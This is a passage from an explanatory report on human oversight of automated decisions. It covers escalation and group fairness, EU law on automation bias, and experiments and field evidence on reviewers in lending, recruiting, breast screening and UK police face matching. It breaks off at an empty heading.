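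For loans, where race and gender should never count, using the blinded decision directly would be simpler and cheaper than escalating. The trigger makes more sense in medicine, where a patient's sex is sometimes relevant and a doctor can judge whether it is. In both settings, the blinded copy lacks only the information somebody chose to remove, so, like a paired-input test, it can't reveal a bias that nobody suspected.

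### Escalation can widen gaps between groups

Escalating uncertain cases usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate, but some groups may gain much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on all five of their datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. When the model abstained on half the cases in a set of sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On photographs of faces sorted by hair colour, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

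This happened because the models had learned shortcuts. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest tube, the usual treatment. A model that learns to look for the tube will confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube yet, and these patients most need the diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, accuracy on the remaining cases is

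$$A(\tau)=\frac{P(\text{margin}\ge\tau)}{P(\text{margin}\ge\tau)+P(\text{margin}\le-\tau)}$$

Raising the confidence threshold removes cases from the middle of the margin distribution. If most of a group's margins are positive, this removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and accuracy improves. If most are negative, it removes a larger share of the right answers, and accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstention always raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and always lowers it for a group that starts below 50%.

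The lender's system starts with accuracy well above 50% for both groups, but escalation can still widen the gap in their error rates. At first the system is wrong about 14% of group A and 19% of group B. Suppose the 8,000 cases it keeps after escalation include 4,900 from group A with 340 errors and 3,100 from group B with 460. Both error rates fall, to 7% and 15%, but the gap grows from 5 points to 8.

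Training the model to do well on its worst-served group before letting it abstain largely solved the problem in these experiments. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group at a similar rate. This training requires data on each person's group, which many organisations don't record.

Groups can also differ in how often their cases are escalated, and the newer evidence on this is less uniform. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups most, because the system has little data on them. It proposes abstaining only when the data are strong enough to rule out both possible decisions as a consistent rule for the subgroup. Cooper and colleagues found more disagreement about men than women in the income data, and so more abstention, but rarely saw such differences elsewhere. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested systems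 that predict how pupils will answer questions. The systems abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender category, but on 15% to 18% for the youngest pupils and 22% to 29% for the oldest. Equal abstention rates don't guarantee equal accuracy on the remaining cases, so they only partly answer the concern Jones and colleagues raised.

Being escalated more often can be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses consumer credit under British law. Applicants from groups with thin credit histories will get uncertain predictions more often, wait longer and depend on which loan officer handles their case. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Cooper and colleagues disagree about the ethics, saying it is arguably better to defer one group's cases more often than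 to decide them less accurately. Who is right depends on whether loan officers decide those cases better than the system would.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show officers every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether this leads to better decisions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds the risk that an institution could deliberately claim uncertainty about people it would rather not serve. An applicant whose case sits in a review queue for months has no refusal to challenge. Publishing escalation rates and waiting times for each group, rather than only approval rates, would reveal this misuse.

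## Experiments on whether reviewers correct the machine

Escalation helps only if the loan officer decides the escalated cases better than the system would have. European law relies on a similar assumption when it treats human involvement as a protection for the applicant.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, the law authorises them, or the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making,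 including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, counts processing as automated when no person intervenes. A loan officer's involvement can therefore determine whether the right applies, but Article 22 sets no standard for how well the officer must decide.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include CV-sorting software and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely, for example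 by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

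Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the company that builds the system must make reviewers aware of the bias, although it arises in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on the reviewer's motivation and workplace. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness rule to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right decision.

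### 1,411 professionals choosing between applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight on people who hire and lend for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring task, the applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could choose how much to repay.

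The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "fair" system used age, education, income and an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" system also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The reviewers were 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking, about half in each country. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the reviewers, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. The screen showed a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic, so users of the generic system could see it give a man marks for being male. The researchers also told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

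Participants followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares the results of these choices with what participants would have achieved by always following the system.

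| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' own choices (points repaid) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Always following the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters' own choices (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Always following the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Access to AI did not improve the professionals' choices, and their choices without it were about as good as random ones. The advantage of following the systems' recommendations is probably overstated, because the systems were scoring the same applicants whose results they had been trained on.

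Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man, and participants favoured applicants from their own country by about 3.5 percentage points. The generic system made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants. This effect was stronger among Italian participants than German ones, although the Italians had shown no bias against Italian applicants when deciding alone. Oversight therefore failed to stop the system from discriminating by nationality.

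The two publications report different results for gender. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the generic system turned the bias against men into a bias against women. The detailed results in the full report show a smaller bias against men overall, and a reversal only among male participants. In both publications, the bias against men disappeared with the fair system. German participants' bias against Italians persisted, even though the fair system ignored nationality. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as without one.

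The evidence that the fair system removed gender bias is weaker than it sounds. The initial bias was 4.2 points, and its reported significance level implies a standard error of about 1.6 to 2.1 points. If the estimate for the fair system was equally precise, even a fall to zero would be less than two standard errors of the change, so it could be due to chance. The effects of the generic system may be similarly uncertain.

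The task also limits what the experiment can establish. The characteristics on the screen and the participants' own traits and preferences together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices made without AI. People who choose almost at random will not correct a machine, but they may do better at work, where they have a whole file and know what a good candidate looks like. Participants did not have to explain a decision to a rejected applicant. The generic system was also the better predictor, so participants who resisted it for the sake of fairness would have expected to earn less.

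### Biased advice about equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 high- and low-status occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and affinity-group memberships to signal whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Across 1,526 screening scenarios, participants chose candidates of every group at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

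That 90% isn't directly comparable with the 55% in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The 90% is the highest rate across conditions, and the candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by accepting a recommendation. In the Centre's experiment, the applicants differed in up to six ways, and participants had just stated their own preferences about each.

This kind of bias is also hard for a reviewer to catch one case at a time, because recommending either of two equally qualified candidates is defensible.

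### How to present an escalated case

In both of these experiments, people saw the AI's advice on every case they decided with its help. An officer who handles only escalated cases could be shown the application alone, or the application with a note that the system was unsure, the system's provisional decision, or both. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested these four options on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Participants had to say whether a photograph contained an animal, which can be difficult when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

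An AI model sorted the photographs and deferred to a person on the 1% where its score fell in an uncertain range. The researchers picked 80 deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified wrongly, and showed them to 198 people recruited online. Each person saw 20 photographs under each option. The table shows the share they classified correctly. The two approximate figures are inferred from the published averages.

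| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the model had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | about 56% |

Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Showing them the model's prediction reduced their accuracy. Compared with no message, a prediction with no note about deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

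Bondi and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to how often people would have agreed with the model anyway. People who had not seen the model's prediction gave the same answer as the model on about 70% of the photographs it got right and 45% of those it got wrong, so a correct prediction could change fewer people's answers. People were also more than twice as likely to move towards the model's answer when they had low confidence in their own, and reviewers of escalated cases will often have low confidence.

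These figures suggest when showing a provisional decision might help. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the prediction would raise average accuracy only when the model was right on more than 63% of the escalated cases:

$$\frac{8.7}{8.7+5.1}\approx 0.63$$

The lender's system is right on 60% of the cases it escalates for confidence below 70%, so by this estimate its officers should decide before seeing the system's answer. The estimate is rough because reviewers might trust a more accurate system more, and because the experiment used photographs rather than loan applications. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result will hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when told about the deferral, but the effects combined differently for each.

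The experiment also shows that accuracy can fall sharply on escalated cases. Participants were right about 60% of the time on the deferred photographs, while past volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs from the project. Part of that drop comes from using different people and deliberately including so many of the model's errors.

### The wider record

Experiments on accuracy support the same conclusion. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

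Combining a person with the AI tended to beat either alone when people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is consistent with the theory of deferral. Most of these experiments gave people advice on every case instead of sending them selected ones, so the results are more relevant to officers who check everything than to escalation.

### Spotting errors and being willing to override

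A reviewer can fail because they can't tell a wrong decision from a right one, or because they notice a problem and accept the decision anyway. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer et al., 2024) separates these two failures with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people detect faint signals.

Suppose each case gives the officer an impression of how likely the system is to be wrong. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The officer overrides whenever the suspicion passes some personal threshold. Let $H$ be the share of wrong decisions the officer overrides and $F$ the share of right decisions the officer overrides by mistake. Then

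$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the officer distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones, and is zero for someone who overrides at random. The criterion, $c$, measures reluctance. It is positive for an officer who seldom overrides and negative for one who often does.

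The lender's 2,000 escalated applications contain 800 wrong decisions and 1,200 right ones. Four invented officers could handle them as follows.

| Officer | $d'$ | $c$ | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 553 | 370 | 617 |
| Reluctant | 1 | 1 | 247 | 80 | 633 |
| Eager | 1 | −0.5 | 673 | 600 | 727 |
| More perceptive | 2 | 0 | 673 | 190 | 317 |

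The first three officers are equally perceptive. Persuading the reluctant one to behave like the neutral one would more than double the number of errors corrected, but it would remove only 16 errors overall, because the officer would also change many more correct decisions to wrong ones. Further encouragement would increase the total number of errors. The more perceptive officer leaves about half as many errors as the neutral one.

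The same officers would do badly on the 8,000 applications that the system decides more confidently, where 10% of its decisions are wrong. The neutral officer would correct 553 errors there but create 2,221 new ones. With a sensitivity of 1, the best policy is to almost never override, and even that would remove only about 11 of the 800 errors. A low override rate may therefore be a sensible response to a system that is usually right, and does not prove automation bias.

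In these terms, the two hiring experiments found nearly opposite failures. The professionals in Italy and Germany freely overrode the machine, but this did not improve their choices, which suggests low sensitivity. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, and report that they observed no automation bias. The people who screened CVs for Wilson and colleagues were too willing to accept a skewed list. Warning reviewers about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, might help the second group but would probably make the first group's decisions noisier.

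The wildlife experiment fits the theory well enough to roughly separate sensitivity from the criterion. When people saw neither message, their answers differed from the model's on 51% of its wrong predictions and about 34% of its right ones. When they saw only the prediction, the shares fell to 42% and about 29%. Sensitivity dropped slightly, from about 0.43 to 0.36, while the criterion nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38, so most of the harm came from a greater reluctance to disagree with the model.

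A reviewer can also apply a different criterion to each group. Suppose an officer with a sensitivity of 1 is neutral about overturning refusals in group A but reluctant in group B. That officer would correct 69% of wrongful refusals in group A and 31% in group B, creating a gap even if the system had treated both groups alike. Gaudeul and colleagues found signs of this when participants overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences.

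### Whether better conditions would help

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments tested reviewers under poor conditions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only information that the AI also had. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said that they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. A loan officer, for example, can call an applicant and ask about a gap in employment.

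Some evidence from real work supports this reply. Bondi and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The score influenced the staff, but they still recognised many of its mistakes. NERDS, a research group, studied a Danish recruitment platform and found that recruiters and AI together produced fairer lists of candidates than either did alone.

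Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44% of the professionals had more than five years in their field, and 55% often used decision-support software. Bondi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed less accurately after receiving wrong advice. The radiologists among them rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, although people had written all of it.

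Awareness doesn't seem to be enough either. Participants in the European experiment were told which system could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the fair one and rated the two equally fair. Their reported reliance on the AI did not predict how often they followed it. Wilson and colleagues found that the AI's bias could still sway people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. An organisation therefore can't check its reviewers' independence by asking them about it, and a warning about automation bias may satisfy Article 14 without changing many decisions.

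Changes to the procedure look more promising than warnings. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), whose work Bondi and colleagues cite, made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them make their own decision first. This reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but people liked the most effective designs least. Such designs also take time, and an office that measures its staff by cases closed per hour will be tempted to drop them.

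Making reviewers responsible for the result can also help. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), which found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for speed would not give an officer the same reason to look harder. Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of taking a brief implicit association test before the task. The test measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. People who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The experiment doesn't establish whether that effect would last through a year of screening.

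Reviewers need authority to override the AI, but having it doesn't make their overrides good ones. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were completely free to reject the AI's advice and often did, but this did not improve their results. An officer who needs a manager's permission for each override may recognise an error and let it stand, which would look like automation bias in the records.

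The professionals interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so training them to recognise discrimination might achieve little if the employer rewards only profitable loans. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends training, rules for overriding, continuous monitoring, and data for reviewers on their own performance and biases. These proposals are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them because no participants received such guidance or feedback.

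Guidance could affect sensitivity, willingness or both. Telling officers to override when in doubt only lowers their threshold. Telling them to check whether a gap in employment was parental leave, and to ask for the employer's letter, helps them recognise a particular error. The lender could test either kind of guidance by giving it to half its officers and measuring $H$ and $F$ for both halves on cases with known answers. Override rates alone would not show whether the guidance helped, because the eager officer in the table overrides far more decisions than the neutral one yet leaves 110 more errors.

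## Human review in real use: recruiting, breast screening and police face matching

Reviewers in working systems have full case files and can make enquiries, both of which most experiments leave out. Records of their work are harder to interpret than experimental results, though, because outside a randomised trial nobody controls which cases people review or how they review them.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

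When an employer brings a vacancy to Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts 15 to 25 suitable people. Since 2023, a recommendation system has first compared the text of the job advertisement with each CV and shown the recruiter 100 candidates. The recruiter can check this list and then search for more people, or skip it and search from scratch. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the AI's list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for 21,695.

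Kaya and Bogers measure fairness by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. This works like an impact ratio, except that the women's share is always the numerator, so the result is above 1 when women do better. To represent the AI working alone, they took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter had contacted for that job.

| | Women-to-men ratio |
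|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone (list skipped) | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, everyone they contacted | 0.854 |
| – people they contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – people they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Men did better in every row, and the combination came closest to balance. Recruiters alone would narrowly pass the four-fifths rule, and the AI alone would fail it. Kaya and Bogers report a statistically significant advantage of 0.063 for the combination over recruiters alone, but the averages in their table differ by only 0.041.

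Much of that smaller gain may come from the choice of jobs. Recruiters decided for themselves when to check the AI's list, often according to the industry and how difficult the job looked. The AI made a list for every job, so the jobs where recruiters checked the list can be compared with the ones where they didn't. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on the checked jobs. The average over all jobs was 0.699, so the ratio on the skipped jobs must have been about 0.68. This gap of 0.03, which was there before recruiters had done anything, is roughly three quarters of the 0.041.

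The comparison between the AI with recruiters and the AI alone is much more reliable, because both can be assessed on the same jobs. Where recruiters checked the AI's list, contacting its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters actually contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Recruiters achieved some of this improvement by choosing within the list and some by searching beyond it.

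It is less clear how the recruiters did this, since Jobindex hides each candidate's name, photograph, date of birth and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers point out that the balance improved as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. On the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.734 among the candidates they saw in the results, 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted. Recruiters may have been aiming for a varied shortlist, consciously or not. Alternatively, they may have undone part of the AI's bias without noticing, simply by looking for relevant experience. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned old biases from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, it may favour CV details that are more common among men but have little to do with the job.

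They also suggest that seeing the AI's list improved the recruiters' later searches, which had a ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list. But this again compares different jobs, and they could not establish how the list would influence later searches. A trial that switched the list on and off at random would settle whether it improves them.

The overall ratio also averages over very different occupations, as a pooled hiring audit does. Men were over-represented in about 85% of the 87 job categories. In childcare, where 64% of the CVs were from women, a woman was only 0.73 times as likely as a man to be contacted. The ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications and 1.39 in executive management. Kaya and Bogers think the executive management ratio may reflect recruiters deliberately compensating for a shortage of women.

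A balanced list isn't evidence that recruiters chose well, either. Jobindex seldom learns who got the job, but it records replies, and about 15% of the people contacted responded positively. Jobs with more balanced lists had very slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.067), so there is no sign that balance reduced interest. But a candidate who is interested in a job may still be wrong for it. Kaya works at Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data, so an outsider can't easily check the analysis.

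With those reservations, the study usefully balances the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals could only accept or reject what was on the screen. Jobindex's recruiters could look beyond the AI's list for people it had missed. A loan officer who sees only escalated applications cannot look for missed applicants in this way.

### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

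Lång and colleagues (2023) describe the rule for routing scans in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first interim paper. A commercial program, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

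The AI therefore decided no case alone, so its coverage, in the lender's terms, was zero. All the savings came from using one human reader instead of two where the risk looked low.

The rule also escalates on risk, whereas the lender escalates on low confidence. In screening, the two criteria select nearly the same scans. Only about five or six women in every thousand have a cancer that screening finds, so even among the highest-scoring scans most women are healthy, and those are the scans on which "no cancer" is least certain. Missing a cancer also does far more harm than an extra reading, so a second reading is worthwhile even when the probability of cancer is quite low.

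The table combines figures from the second interim paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025), with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening …* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings.

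| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | about 61,000 | about 110,000 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, so the false alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups. The number of readings fell by 44%. The AI group had 61,000 readings for about 53,000 women, or 1.15 per woman, so at most about 15% of the scans had a second reader.

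Interval cancers matter most for judging whether it was safe to drop the second reader, since they include tumours that a lone radiologist missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the range is just inside that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that the new arrangement is not much worse than double reading on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

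The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive, but it needs some care. With $S$ for the cancers found at screening and $I$ for the interval cancers,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{S}{S+I}$$

Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. Had the AI group found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. So 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points of improvement don't depend on a reduction in interval cancers. Some of the 76 extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused problems, and finding those would have led to needless treatment. But 53 of the 76 were invasive, and many of those would probably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger and harder to treat. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of the extra cancers were of each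 kind.

The trial tested the routing rule together with the AI's score and marks, which the radiologists could see, so its results don't separate the effect of sending the right scans to two people from the effect of helping whoever read them. A screening service that copied the rule but hid the marks might get different results. The researchers also did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the arrangement works equally well for every ethnic group. Still, the trial assigned women to the arrangements at random, which avoids the problem that undermines the comparison between recruiters at Jobindex.

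### The police database and its test

British police use face matching to identify people in images from CCTV, phones and doorbells. An operator submits the image to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An algorithm from the German company Cognitec then returns the most similar faces, leaving out any that score below a similarity threshold. The operator compares these faces with the image by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it had commissioned.

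The threshold determines how many wrong faces the operator has to reject. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was also in the database. In another 3,914 it was absent, so any face above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the share of searches with each result.

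| Threshold | Correct match found | False positive, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.80, a search with a Black volunteer's face was more than 100 times as likely to produce a false positive as one with a white volunteer's face. That ratio is very imprecise, because the white figure of 0.04% probably comes from a single false match, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about four while the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 39, so a force that reported only the ratio could make a much worse setting look fairer. The false positive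 rate also differed by age. At 0.80 it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

A false positive harms someone in the database who happens to look like the person in the CCTV image and is usually of the same sex and ethnic group.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the algorithm then found the correct match for 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. This disparity is a less serious problem for police work than false positives, because failing to recognise a suspect doesn't put an innocent person in custody, though it can leave a victim's case unsolved.

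The real false positive rate is probably higher than the table shows. The police database holds about 19 million photographs, compared with 180,000 in the test, so each search has many more chances to hit a lookalike. If every comparison carried the same independent risk, a false positive rate of 0.2% would become about 19%. That is only a rough guide, because the risks aren't independent and the real database has a different mix of people, but a setting that looked safe in the test may not be safe in real use. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well lit, unlike a typical CCTV frame.

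The mix of people whom police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The laboratory recalculated the results as if searches were proportional to arrests, of which Black women make up about 1% and Asian men about 7%. With a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the false top matches and Asian men 27%. These figures are still based on the test's evenly balanced database, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't describe actual suspects.

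### A higher threshold that lasted a month

The public learned of the bias in December 2025, but police chiefs had known since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, that the council first ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

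The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't establish the serious loss of "operational effectiveness" that the documents describe, because a possible match is only a face that scores above the threshold. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by about 7 percentage points and removed every false match, so on good photographs most of the lost leads would have been false. On blurred images, where even correct matches score lower, more of them may have been real. To tell whether the lost leads were mostly real or false, the council needed to know how many matches operators and investigators went on to confirm before and after the change. Wilding and Boffey don't report that figure.

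The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24, about 1.5%. Scottish practice and record-keeping may differ from those of other forces, but if the share is similar elsewhere, nearly all the faces that operators see belong to the wrong person.

The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. The *Summary* reports that over 99% of correct matches are found at the operational setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's table. The differences between groups are large at those thresholds, but the *Summary* describes the bias as arising only "in a limited set of circumstances".

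The secrecy extended to Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, which learned of the bias only days before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### Visual checks as the safeguard

With the threshold back down, human review was the protection against false matches. The *Summary* states that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every potential match, and that they always look for other evidence before acting. It adds that these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. Police reissued their training and guidance in response to the findings.

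Nobody had measured whether the checks work. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, and its report lists operators' correction of bias as outside its scope. The Home Office therefore had precise figures only for the algorithm's bias.

A purely visual check is open to doubt because the algorithm has already searched 19 million photographs for the faces most like the suspect's. An innocent person found by that search will look like the suspect, so an officer who then compares the two faces is using much the same evidence again.

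Suppose 1,000 searches each return one face, and 100 of these are the right person. Officers compare the photographs and accept 90 of the right faces, along with 30% of the 900 wrong ones, because those are all lookalikes. That leaves 360 suspects, a quarter of whom are the right person. Officers then check where each suspect was at the time, which clears 95% of the wrong people and mistakenly clears 5% of the right ones. About 99 suspects remain, and 86% of them are the right person. These percentages are invented, but a second officer comparing the same photographs really would be fooled by many of the same lookalikes, whereas a suspect's whereabouts have nothing to do with their face.

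A case in Thames Valley went wrong in this way. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Choudhury says the man on the CCTV footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. When police came to his home, he offered to prove he had been in meetings in Southampton that day, but they held him for nearly ten hours. His photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

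Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but its spokesperson defended the arrest as based on the officers' own visual assessment. Both can be true, because the algorithm picked a man who looked somewhat similar and the officers agreed that he did. A phone call to his employer might have provided information that neither the algorithm nor the photograph could.

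One case can't show how often this happens. According to the police chiefs' documents, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. But such a count includes only errors that somebody recognises and reports, and it leaves out people whom police questioned and let go.

### What the inspectors found

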